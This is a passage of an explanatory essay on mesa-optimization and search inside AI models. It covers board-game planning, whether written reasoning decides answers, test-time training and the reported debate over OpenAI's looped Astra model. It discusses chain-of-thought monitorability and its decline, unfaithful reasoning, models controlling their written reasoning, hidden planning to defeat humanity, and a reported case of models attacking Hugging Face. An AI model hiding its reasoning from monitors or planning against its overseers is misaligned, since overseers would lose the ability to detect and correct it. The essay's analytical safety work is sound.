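A small example shows what developers know about a system with built-in search. A player can choose among three moves, and the opponent has three replies to each. A learned value function estimates the player's chance of winning from each of the nine resulting positions.

| Move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
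| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, so each move is worth the lowest value in its row. The search picks B, which guarantees 0.5. A shortcut that averaged each row would pick A, because A averages 0.63 and B averages 0.60.

Now suppose that the value function overrates positions in which the player is a piece ahead, and gives the position after A and the third reply 0.6 instead of 0.2. The lowest value for A becomes 0.6, and the search picks A. The search code hasn't changed. The decision changed because of a number from a neural network, and reading the code wouldn't reveal why the network produced that number.

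In a board game, the rules limit this problem because every finished game has a definite result, which training uses to correct the value function. A system that plans a company's strategy may never get such clear correction. Wider search can also make a flawed value function more harmful, because the more positions the search examines, the more likely it is to find one that the function overrates. With built-in search, developers therefore know where to look for the objective, but they still have to get it right. The flight-booking assistant had the same weakness, since it searched perfectly with a bad score.

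### External and internal planning in board games

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built two kinds of search, one run by outside code and one written out by the model. They first trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer only on games in text form. Given a position, it lists legal moves with a chance of winning for each, then names the best one. For chess, the chances of winning in its training data came from Stockfish, a strong conventional engine that searches, so the model had already amortized some of Stockfish's search.

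For external planning, a Monte Carlo tree search program used the model to evaluate positions. The model also determined the board position after each move and whether the game was over, so the program needed no separate software to implement the rules, except in Hex. The chess ratings rose with the number of simulations, each of which follows one line down the tree.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
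|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

These figures are rough, because the researchers calibrated them against ratings for fast games that the search versions are too slow to play. Still, the model played very well without the outside search and gained 286 points from 2,000 simulations, so further search helped even after training on the output of a strong search engine.

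For internal planning, the researchers turned search trees into text and trained the model to write such trees itself. The model lists promising moves, writes down the positions they lead to, evaluates those positions, and carries the results back to the first move. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far to look ahead. In a sample of 5,980 positions, the model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and larger trees led to stronger play. In one position, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After following its three best moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

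The results don't show whether internal or external search is better. The largest tree in the internal-search tests covered four moves at each of two levels, or about 20 positions, while the external-search tests used up to 2,000 simulations. The researchers also stopped the internal-search games once either side had a decisive lead, because the model sometimes moved pieces aimlessly when it was winning.

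The methods differ more clearly in where the search came from. People wrote the search used in external planning, whereas in internal planning the model learned to search during training, along with the values it uses to rank moves. The resulting model seems to meet the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, even though people chose the algorithm it imitates and can read every step. Training on search produced a model that searches, but it does so across many forward passes, so this case provides little evidence about what happens within one.

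### How systematic written reasoning is

Reasoning models are the most important case today. They write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers shape that text with reinforcement learning, often by rewarding correct final answers. If trying another approach after a failure leads to more correct answers, training will make the model do this more often, without developers having to specify a search tree.

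At first it was unclear whether the result counted as search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined reasoning from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and similar models on a mathematics problem. It found repeated steps and steps that didn't follow from the ones before. It hypothesized that developers had trained the models on examples of search, but didn't claim that the models ran a tree search at test time.

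Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argued that such models wander through possible solutions without covering them systematically. They illustrate the cost with a tree of yes-or-no decisions. If the tree has depth d and m correct endpoints, and the model remembers to explore any given branch with probability q, its chance of finding at least one correct endpoint is

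1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95 and m = 10, the chance is 99% at depth 20, 57% at depth 50 and 6% at depth 100. A model that drops one branch in twenty would score almost perfectly on a benchmark of shallow problems but fail on deep ones.

The experiments found lapses of this kind. On a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model alternated between the same two attempts 90 times and ran out of tokens. When asked to list every distinct ordering of some items, all six models tested covered a smaller share as the number of orderings grew. They included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since replaced, so we can infer little about current systems from the depths at which they failed. The formula still explains why success on short problems is weak evidence of systematic search.

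### Whether the written search decides the answer

A model might write down a good search and then ignore it. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four-in-a-row, played on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers held a tournament among 27 models and studied the 14 whose full reasoning they could obtain. They used another language model, GPT-5, to convert 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves considered, and checked samples of these against trees made by people.

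Models that wrote larger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also did better at its high reasoning setting than at medium, with the same weights, so the extra written reasoning helped. But the models looked ahead only 1.8 moves on average, counting both players' moves, while earlier research estimated four to six for human players. When the researchers accounted for how many first moves a model considered, looking further ahead no longer predicted how often it won.

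The researchers then tried to predict each choice from the tree the model had written. A "full-tree" formula carried values back from the ends of the tree, as in the worked example. A "myopic" formula scored the board immediately after each first move and ignored everything later. The myopic formula fitted better for every model analysed. On turns where only one formula predicted the move correctly, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times. In the worked example, a myopic player could write out all nine replies and still choose A because the board looks good right after that move.

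Both formulas score positions with a simple rule from research on human players, and the models may evaluate positions differently. The researchers therefore also deleted selected paragraphs from the models' reasoning, and the choice of move again depended mostly on the shallow part of the search. Written search in these models mainly adds options, and much of the choice among them seems to depend on the network's internal evaluation.

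Outside games, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that the written reasoning of frontier models sometimes misrepresents how they reached an answer, even when nobody prompts them to. Models trained to think before answering were generally more faithful, though not entirely so.

### What the training does to the unwritten part

The same weights produce a model's written reasoning and the hidden computation behind each token, so training that rewards one will change the other. If developers also trained the model to immediately give the answers it had reached through long reasoning, they would be repeating AlphaZero's training loop with text in place of the tree search.

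Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for internal changes in three small language models trained to play tic-tac-toe with reinforcement learning. The models wrote out reasoning before each move. After training, they chose the best move in 27–76% of positions, depending on the model and setting, compared with 0.4–8.0% for untrained versions that had to use the same answer format.

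The models' internal representation of strategy changed much less. In a middle layer of the best model, a measure of how clearly the network separated early from late positions rose from 274 to 2,330. The same measure for strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, rose only from 82 to 194. The model chose corresponding moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57% of the time. Nagar and Tan conclude that training mostly taught the models to make better use of information already explicit in the prompt.

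This is some evidence that rewarding written reasoning doesn't automatically build a planner inside the network. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues had used tic-tac-toe as their example of a game that simple rules can solve. The measure also tracks which information dominates the network's activity, so it could miss information that affects a move without dominating. A more direct test would give a large model hard planning problems before and after reinforcement learning, without letting it write out any steps either time.

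Models that reason in hidden states may behave differently. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) decoded each step of a looped model and reports that the model explored several candidates, committed to one superficially similar to the answer, and often backtracked if that candidate was wrong. Neither the architecture nor the training objective prescribed this behavior. If the finding holds up, it goes against the pattern of plain refinement in other looped language models. However, as with Coconut, the decoded steps alone can't show that the model weighs candidates against each other. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) described reinforcement learning for such models as largely unexplored, so its effects on them are mostly unknown.

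### The Translucent Thoughts hypotheses

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Fabien Roger, in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, forecast that serious planning would stay in text. He proposed three hypotheses:

- The first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks will have language models at their core.
- A single forward pass of such a model can't find an effective plan to defeat humanity.
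- The models will solve complex tasks by writing intermediate steps in English or another human language.

He gave about a 20% chance that all three would hold, assuming that such systems arrive before 2030.

The argument depends on how many steps a model can compute in sequence, which its number of layers limits in a single pass. Roger expected transformers to have fewer than 2,000 layers before 2030, because larger ones would cost too much to train. A person needs minutes to devise a complex deceptive plan, which is more than 100,000 sequential steps if a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire. Training could give a network shortcuts that replace some of this planning, but he doubted that it would do so for a takeover, since nothing in training rewards the first 1% of such a plan. A model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps than a single pass allows. Even if only one token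 in ten carries useful information, writing 4,000 tokens gives it 400 times as many steps.

Roger listed ways he could be wrong. A few thousand steps might be enough if a network uses them more efficiently than a brain does. A system with extraordinary hacking skills might not need much planning. Designs with more internal steps might become dominant, or reinforcement learning might replace English with a private code.

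Three and a half years later, the forecast describes reasoning models well, since they do their hardest reasoning in long written chains. No ordinary transformer is close to 2,000 layers, and according to OpenAI, Astra's loops add only modest depth. The tournament results suggest that models of that generation planned only a few moves ahead even with unlimited room to write, which makes elaborate plans in a single pass less plausible.

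A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that a model could get around the limit with filler tokens, like the blank tokens in Cheng and Zhang's experiment. Filler can improve results on some problems, but it adds little sequential depth.

The weakest part of the forecast is Roger's claim that designs which pass hidden states from token to token won't outcompete text. He called choosing one token at a time "a feature, not a bug", because it removes noise and commits the model to one line of reasoning. He also thought a hidden channel would be hard to train because reinforcement learning would have to build it from very rare rewards. The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 avoided that difficulty by learning to use its hidden link while still learning to predict text. Its gains were small, so text hasn't lost its advantage yet, but the link added little overhead. If larger models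 gain more from such links, developers will have a reason to use them, and planning could then move out of the text without changing the number of layers.

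## What changes when a model learns while it runs

Looped layers and test-time search give a system more computation, but the model's weights stay fixed after training. Hobbhahn and Peigné's other caveat in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* is about the distinction between forward and backward pass, and seems to concern designs whose weights keep changing. They don't explain the caveat, so any account of it has to be reconstructed from the rest of their argument.

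### Why the separation might matter

An ordinary model runs only forward passes when in use, so any optimizing it does then has to happen in its activations. Hobbhahn and Peigné doubt that such a model would build gradient descent out of its own layers. A model that could also run backward passes in use wouldn't have to, because the software would supply gradient descent.

Separating training from deployment also lets researchers examine a model just once. The weights they inspect before release are the ones customers will use, so a finding about how the network chooses its answers stays true after release. If the weights keep changing, the finding describes only the version the researchers saw.

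Hobbhahn and Peigné may have had only one of these points in mind. Neither point depends on the backward pass itself, and some training methods don't use one. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and the network adjusts first its activity and then its weights to reduce the prediction errors. Equilibrium propagation lets a network settle into a stable state, nudges its output towards the right answer, and changes each weight according to how the settled state shifts. The forward-forward algorithm uses a second forward pass on false examples, and trains each layer to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones.

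Experiments with these methods have mostly used small image-recognition networks, and nobody appears to have trained a large language model with any of them. A network trained this way and then frozen would have the same limits in use as any other frozen network. Conversely, researchers have built a recurrent network that carries out backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, entirely within its forward computation. Whether learning stops before use matters more for mesa-optimization than how training computes the weight changes.

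### A layer that trains a small model as it reads

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built a layer whose hidden state is itself a small model, with weights W that change as the layer reads. For each token, learned matrices compute three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. The inner model f practises predicting the value from the key, with the loss

‖f(key; W) − value‖².

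The layer takes a gradient step on this loss, then computes its output by applying the updated model to the query. It replaces attention, which stores every earlier key and value and looks through all of them for each new token.

Ordinary training, which Sun and colleagues call the outer loop, sets the matrices and the rest of the network. The inner loop trains only W, separately for each text.

Suppose keys and values are single numbers and the inner model is value = w × key. The weight w starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error, so each step adds 0.1 × (value − w × key) × key to w. The layer reads the key-value pairs (1, 2) and then (2, 4).

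- At the first pair the model predicts 0 instead of 2. The step is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, so w becomes 0.2.
- At the second pair it predicts 0.4 instead of 4. The step is 0.1 × 3.6 × 2 = 0.72, so w becomes 0.92.

Setting w = 2 fits both pairs exactly. If the next query is 3, the layer outputs 2.76, while the exact rule gives 6. A second pass over both pairs would raise w only to about 1.42, so a layer that takes single gradient steps learns a pattern only after processing it several times.

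Sun and colleagues computed the gradients for 16 tokens at a time because modern chips are slow at long chains of small steps. They tested models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Like transformers, models with the new layers kept getting better at predicting the next token as the text grew longer, while Mamba, a recurrent design, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens.

### Solving the inner problem exactly

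*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient step with the best solution for everything the layer has read so far. The layer doesn't have to store the pairs to do this. In the example, it would keep two running totals, the sum of key × value and the sum of key². These are 2 and 1 after the first pair and 10 and 5 after the second, so dividing the first total by the second gives w = 2 both times.

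The real layer adds a small penalty on large weights, which would pull the answer slightly below 2. It can also gradually reduce the influence of older pairs, which helps when a text changes subject. Because real keys are lists of numbers, the division becomes a system of equations, which the layer solves with an iterative method called conjugate gradients.

The number of iterations can vary with the text. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to use 30 iterations, then let each part of a layer stop once its remaining error was small enough. This cut the average to about nine iterations without making the model's predictions worse. In each layer, only one or two of the attention-like heads needed more iterations as the text grew longer.

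MesaNet runs an optimization of variable length inside a forward pass, which Hobbhahn and Peigné thought transformers very likely couldn't do. Because programmers wrote the optimization, it is also clean in Hobbhahn and Peigné's sense and sits in a module that is easy to find. Their reasons for expecting messy optimization are about what training builds from ordinary layers, so they don't apply here.

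*MesaNet*, an ICLR 2026 paper, compares models that differ only in the layer that carries information between tokens. Each has about 1 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens. On reasoning tests that require using more of the text than the last few words, the MesaNet model averaged 45.0%, slightly better than the other recurrent designs and slightly worse than the transformer's 45.5%. It was better than the transformer at unscrambling words after seeing 100 examples (10.1% against 7.0%) but worse at retrieving facts from the text (41.8% against 52.3%).

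A transformer limited to the latest 1,024 tokens scored 45.7% on the same reasoning tests. So the inner optimizer makes MesaNet a strong recurrent model, but these tests don't show that it can reason in ways that ordinary attention can't. MesaNet also uses more computation than competing recurrent models, which von Oswald and colleagues consider its biggest shortcoming.

### Whether the inner weights are really weights

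Sun and colleagues describe W as "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". The layer computes it from the text and discards it afterwards, as a recurrent network does with its hidden state. If W is described this way, the weights produced by training stay fixed while the model runs, and Hobbhahn and Peigné's caveat about backward passes is a special case of their caveat about recurrence.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), by contrast, argue in *Nested Learning* that there is no clear border between training and use. They treat a model as a set of learning problems that run at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to every token, while the components that store knowledge from training stay fixed after release. On this view, training is the slowest kind of learning, with the whole training set as its input. Attention counts as learning because its output is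 also the solution to a small regression problem, though it reaches that solution without gradient steps.

Both descriptions fit the same equations, so choosing between them can't settle a safety question. Two practical differences remain. One is how much the changing part can store, since a few thousand numbers can hold much less than a large network. The other is whether the changes persist after the text ends.

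### Larger inner models

Titans, an earlier design by Behrouz and others, also trains an inner model to predict values from keys, but it adds momentum to the update, so each step includes part of the previous one. If each step in the example included half the previous one, the second step would be 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.82, and w would reach 1.02 instead of 0.92.

*Nested Learning* extends this with a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. For example, three blocks might update every 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens. The fastest block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while the slowest retains information longer. Behrouz and colleagues combine such a chain with a component that learns its own update rule, and call the result Hope. They report promising results on learning a new language, answering questions about new documents and handling long texts.

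Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped keys and values from the inner objective. Their model is a transformer whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step to reduce its error in predicting those tokens, the same error that ordinary training reduces. The step changes one component in each block in the last quarter of the transformer. A second component in each of these blocks stays frozen, which protects what the model learned in training.

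Continuing to train an ordinary model in this way doesn't help much. In a small test without attention, it barely improved predictions. The outer loop therefore has to train the starting weights so that the model does well after updating them. To do that, it computes how changing the starting weights would alter every later gradient step. With these starting weights, the small test model did almost as well as one with full attention.

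A model with 3 billion parameters that used the method and was trained on 164 billion tokens predicted text slightly better than one with full attention, at every length up to 128,000 tokens. It also read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. But it compresses what it reads and loses details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, the model found it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Training on short texts, which developers use for most of their training, was 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer.

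The choice of inner objective affected prediction error. In models with 760 million parameters, a design based on keys and values reduced the error from 2.827 to 2.818, and the next-token version reduced it to 2.805. The next-token version also had about five times as many inner weights, 88 million, or roughly 12% of the model.

Test-time training has been tested at a larger scale on video generation than on language modeling. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang et al., 2026) applied it to a video-generation model with 14 billion parameters and sequences of up to 56,000 tokens.

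### What the inner optimizer is trying to do

MesaNet's layer is an optimizer by the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), because it searches possible inner weights for the ones with the smallest error. But it isn't a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, since people designed it. It is closer to a hard-coded tree search than to the unplanned search that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

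MesaNet's layer also has a different kind of objective from a chess program's. The chess program's search predicts what will happen on the board after each move, while the layer looks for a rule that would have predicted the values from the keys. The layer's objective doesn't refer to the world or to the effects of the model's answers. A better solution gives the layer a more accurate memory of the text, but no reason to obtain resources or avoid being switched off, as an objective about future events might. In an earlier forum discussion of gradient descent inside transformers, one participant thought that most of the arguments about dangerous optimizers don't apply to an objective that ignores consequences. Another replied that the 2019 definition doesn't require an objective about consequences.

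Both views are right, so deciding whether to call the model an "optimizer" resolves little here. For safety, whether a model is fitting a rule or choosing an action matters more than whether it uses clean search or heuristics.

The designers choose only the form of the objective, the squared error. The outer loop learns the matrices that turn a token into a key and a value, so it determines the inner model's inputs and targets. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves connect this to mesa-optimization, noting that training discovers the inner objectives but not the inner optimizers. In the ordinary transformers they had studied in 2023, by contrast, the optimization was itself learned. Hope learns its update rule, so training shapes part of its optimizer as well.

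Other systems use a reward as the inner objective. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier versions of each problem and trained on them with reinforcement learning before answering. That objective depends on whether the system's outputs succeed, so it is closer to the kind Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. If a developer used the same method for an agent that sends messages or spends money, the inner loop would strengthen whatever actions earned reward in the world. The argument that inner objectives are harmless because they concern prediction would no longer apply.

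### A safer optimizer or an additional level

A built-in inner optimizer could make an unplanned one less likely. Hubinger and colleagues argued that optimization tends to happen at whichever level it brings the most benefit. If a network needs to learn rules from its text and already has a layer that does this well, building gradient descent out of other layers would bring less benefit.

The designed optimizer only learns how values relate to keys, and a rule such as "each value is twice its key" doesn't determine which move to play. Training on a task that rewards looking ahead would favor planning as much as before, and planning might be easier to learn because the inner weights could store partial results. If the network learned to plan, it would contain a second optimizer that nobody designed, alongside the designed one.

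An unplanned optimizer could also form in the inner weights. This seems far-fetched for a linear model with a few thousand weights, because the model can only multiply and add. A network of 88 million weights that learns to predict text is large enough to contain something more complicated, but there is little opportunity for it to develop from nothing. A text of 128,000 tokens allows only 128 gradient steps, while the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on over a million times as many tokens.

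The starting weights are a more plausible source. The outer loop selects them by how well they perform after updating, so it could in principle favor weights that contain no working search at first but develop one after a few hundred steps on a suitable text. No experiment has shown this. The tests of MesaNet and of the next-token method measured prediction, recall and speed, and MesaNet's also included standard language benchmarks, but none measured planning. Cheng and Zhang's method of moving latent thoughts between matched problems might work here if inner weights were moved instead.

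A designed inner objective makes that optimizer easier to understand, but it reveals little about the rest of the system, as with the search code of a chess program.

### Memory that lasts beyond one text

Most test-time training discards its changes when the text or problem ends. In late 2025, Behrouz et al. and Tandon et al. both described deployed systems as largely static, apart from what fits in the context. Behrouz et al. compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

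Developers can add lasting memory without changing the weights. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes agents with memories that update at different speeds, an idea taken from *Nested Learning*. Each agent keeps recent prompts and responses in one store and copies the frequent or important ones to a longer-lasting store. In a test with 310 prompts, the system found a match in its stores 47.7% of the time. The language model stays the same, but its answers can depend on anything stored from earlier conversations. A more powerful such memory would put a model in the middle of Hobbhahn and Peigné's spectrum of danger.

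The designs differ in how long an examination before release remains useful.

| Design | What changes in use | What remains for the next task | What the examination covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Activations | Nothing | The weights in use |
| Transformer with an outside store | Activations and the store | The stored records | The weights, but not later records |
| Test-time training with a reset | Some weights | Nothing | The starting weights and the update rule |
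| Test-time training without a reset | Some weights | The changed weights | The first version |
| Regular retraining by the developer | Any of the weights | The changed weights | One version, until the next update |

Even if a model's weights are reset, the starting weights may be a poor guide to its later behaviour. Tandon and colleagues found that their model beat full attention on the first 1,000 tokens, before it had taken any gradient steps. Their explanation is that the starting weights only have to be good at the beginning of a text, since updates will produce new weights for the rest. If so, researchers who examined only the starting weights would learn mostly about the model's behaviour on the first 1,000 tokens. They would also need to run the model on long texts and examine the updated model.

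The model also learns from its own output. Once it has written 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on them as if it had read them. When it continued books for 8,000 tokens, another language model rated its text as more predictable than text generated with full attention. About 20 samples also looked reasonable to the researchers. This is a short test for a process that could reinforce its own errors, and it didn't include long chains of thought, where self-training might matter most.

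Without a reset, the number of versions also becomes a problem. If a developer retrains a chatbot every hour, all users still have the same version at any moment, so the developer could at least test each new one. Tandon and colleagues contrast this with personal learning, the way each human brain learns from one life. A system with a million users could then have a million different sets of weights, and the developer would learn only a limited amount about the others by testing one.

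Some evidence suggests that these changes depend on the model's earlier behaviour. Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that learning during use could amplify a model's existing behaviour, whether safe or unsafe, while harmless data left its safety about the same. Examining a model before release might therefore indicate the direction of later changes, but not their size. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and learned for only 250 steps, so the finding may not hold for years of use.

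Memory that updates at several speeds would make unwanted changes harder to undo. Behrouz and colleagues designed their chain of blocks so that knowledge lost from one block can survive in a slower one and return from there. This helps the model retain useful knowledge, but it could also bring back an unwanted behavior after a developer had removed it from the block where it first appeared.

Developers still have a reason to drop the reset, because experience from one task often helps with the next. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot controller that adapted to video from its workstation and improved much more when it kept its changes instead of resetting them.

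## Whether internal search would still grow gradually and be detectable

Based on the heuristics view, Hobbhahn and Peigné expected mesa-optimization to grow gradually as heuristics accumulate, with no single mechanism whose appearance would show that it had begun. They also expected toy models to reveal little about it. Whether growth is gradual depends partly on how developers add depth. Adding layers requires a new and expensive training run, whereas a looped model can take more steps by reusing its existing layers.

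### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model Astra as a looped transformer. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report compared the design to Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter research model, and said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep Astra's written reasoning legible.

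The report caused alarm anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the choice was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and he urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had already co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes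 of this kind.

Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. His reply doesn't confirm that Astra loops. Raschka thinks Astra very likely does, but notes that twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement about depth equally well.

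OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* supposes 120 for illustration, which would allow Astra up to 240 layer applications per token. A model could reach that total by running 240 layers once, 120 layers twice or 60 layers four times. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, and argues that 32 layers run twice are not inherently harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

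These designs differ in how easily someone could add steps later. The 240-layer model stays at 240 steps, but the 60-layer model would reach 960 if its developer changed the number of loops from 4 to 16. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research therefore described the loop count as a possible "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and get a correspondingly better model. He also asked whether Astra's hidden reasoning was already above the trend, and whether the design would make it natural to add far more loops in future training runs. He would be much less concerned if extra loops brought little benefit.

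If the kind of dial Greenblatt worries about works, a model's capacity for hidden search could jump from one day to the next without further training. Researchers who had studied the model at the low setting would have no record of the change building up.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI's safety report on Astra describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes this and cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

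An odds ratio of 8.6 can correspond to very different gaps in success rate. If Fable 5.1 solved 20% of the tasks (odds of 1 to 4), Astra would solve 68%. If Fable 5.1 solved only 2%, Astra would solve about 15%. Either gap would be large for models released within days of each other, and it looks like the above-trend jump that Greenblatt asked about. But the two models come from different companies and differ in much more than architecture, so we can't attribute the gap to looping from this test.

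Raschka doubts that looping explains the loss of monitorability. The safety report links the decline mostly to shorter and less informative reasoning, and stronger models tend to write less regardless of design. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, but nobody considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer tokens.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In an open letter, they warned that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. They connect their dismissal to their work on this problem, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had made statements similar to Pachocki's about Astra's depth in September, so accepting his figure evidently didn't resolve their concerns about monitoring.

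More evidence came in November with OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by Pachocki. It measures monitorability indirectly, by how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control what their chain of thought contains. Better next-token prediction and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase control. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

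In September, Pachocki attributed the decline in monitorability to causes unrelated to architecture, and the November study adds architecture as another cause. The two claims are compatible, because monitorability could have kept falling without any change of design, and a change of design could have made it fall faster. Inc. Russia, which reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, also mentions a commercial cause. A fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power to run.

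OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes which abilities appeared as models' perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token on average, so lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the level at which fluent conversation appeared. It was about 0.91 for GPT-4, where productive use of written reasoning appeared. It has now fallen below 0.8, where what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared. He stresses that it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. A developer could therefore follow a scaling law for perplexity closely and still not know when a model would begin to plan internally.

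The curve wasn't steady either. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi reads the published graph as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a large improvement by GPT-6.2. He mentions that a change in how the models divide text into tokens might distort the comparison, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape is a measurement artefact. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model predicts better because it learned more shortcuts or because it took more steps.

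### How far the dial turns in published models

Developers of smaller looped models have published their loop counts. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* lists many of these counts from an AI model's summary. Its author had not read most of the papers, so the figures need some caution. Raschka separately gives the same count for Ouro and compatible settings for Huginn. He also describes SMELT, a family of looped models from September 2026.

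| Model | Parameters | Loops | Layer applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training | 132 at 32 loops |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie | 20 billion, about 2 billion in use per token | 2 | Not given |
| SMELT | Up to 54 billion, not counting embeddings | 2, for the middle half of the layers | 1.5 times the number of layers |

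The largest models in the table use the fewest loops. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved the model slightly, but slowed training and made it less stable. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which would be a strong incentive to loop as much as possible. SMELT used a stricter comparison, matching looped and ordinary models on approximate computation per token, number of parameters and memory needs, and estimated a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training compute. That saving is a good reason to use two loops, but it isn't evidence for using many more.

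Running a trained model for more loops has had mixed results. Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro gets worse when it runs more loops than in training, while Huginn stays the same or improves. Huginn's result is less surprising because its developers varied the number of loops at random during training and occasionally went as high as 64, so running it at 64 loops only partly tests whether a model can go beyond its training. The benefit also depends on the task. Raschka reports that Huginn largely stops improving after about eight loops on a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, but benefits from more loops on school mathematics and coding.

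The AI-written summary also cites a study by Fu and colleagues, in which plain looped transformers with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A stabilized version could be trained with up to 12 loops, but became unpredictable when run with more loops than it was trained on. If these findings hold for larger models, nobody could expect Astra to plan much better just because it was set to run 100 loops. A developer could still train a model to work with different loop counts by varying the count during training, as Huginn's developers did, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did this.

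A fixed computation budget also limits how many loops are practical. Astral Codex Ten explains that computation spent on each token leaves less for writing further tokens. Looping the whole network four times as often would leave room for about a quarter as many tokens. Models also learn to reason in text by imitating human writing, and nothing comparable exists for teaching them to reason through an unlimited number of loops.

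Extra loops may also change which kinds of computation training favors. In *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 study that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much information a model could memorize but improved its results on multi-step mathematics. More loops therefore let a model compute for longer without storing many more shortcuts. This favors learning a procedure the model can repeat over adding heuristics one by one, which could make internal search grow less gradually.

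### How much can happen in a few hundred layers

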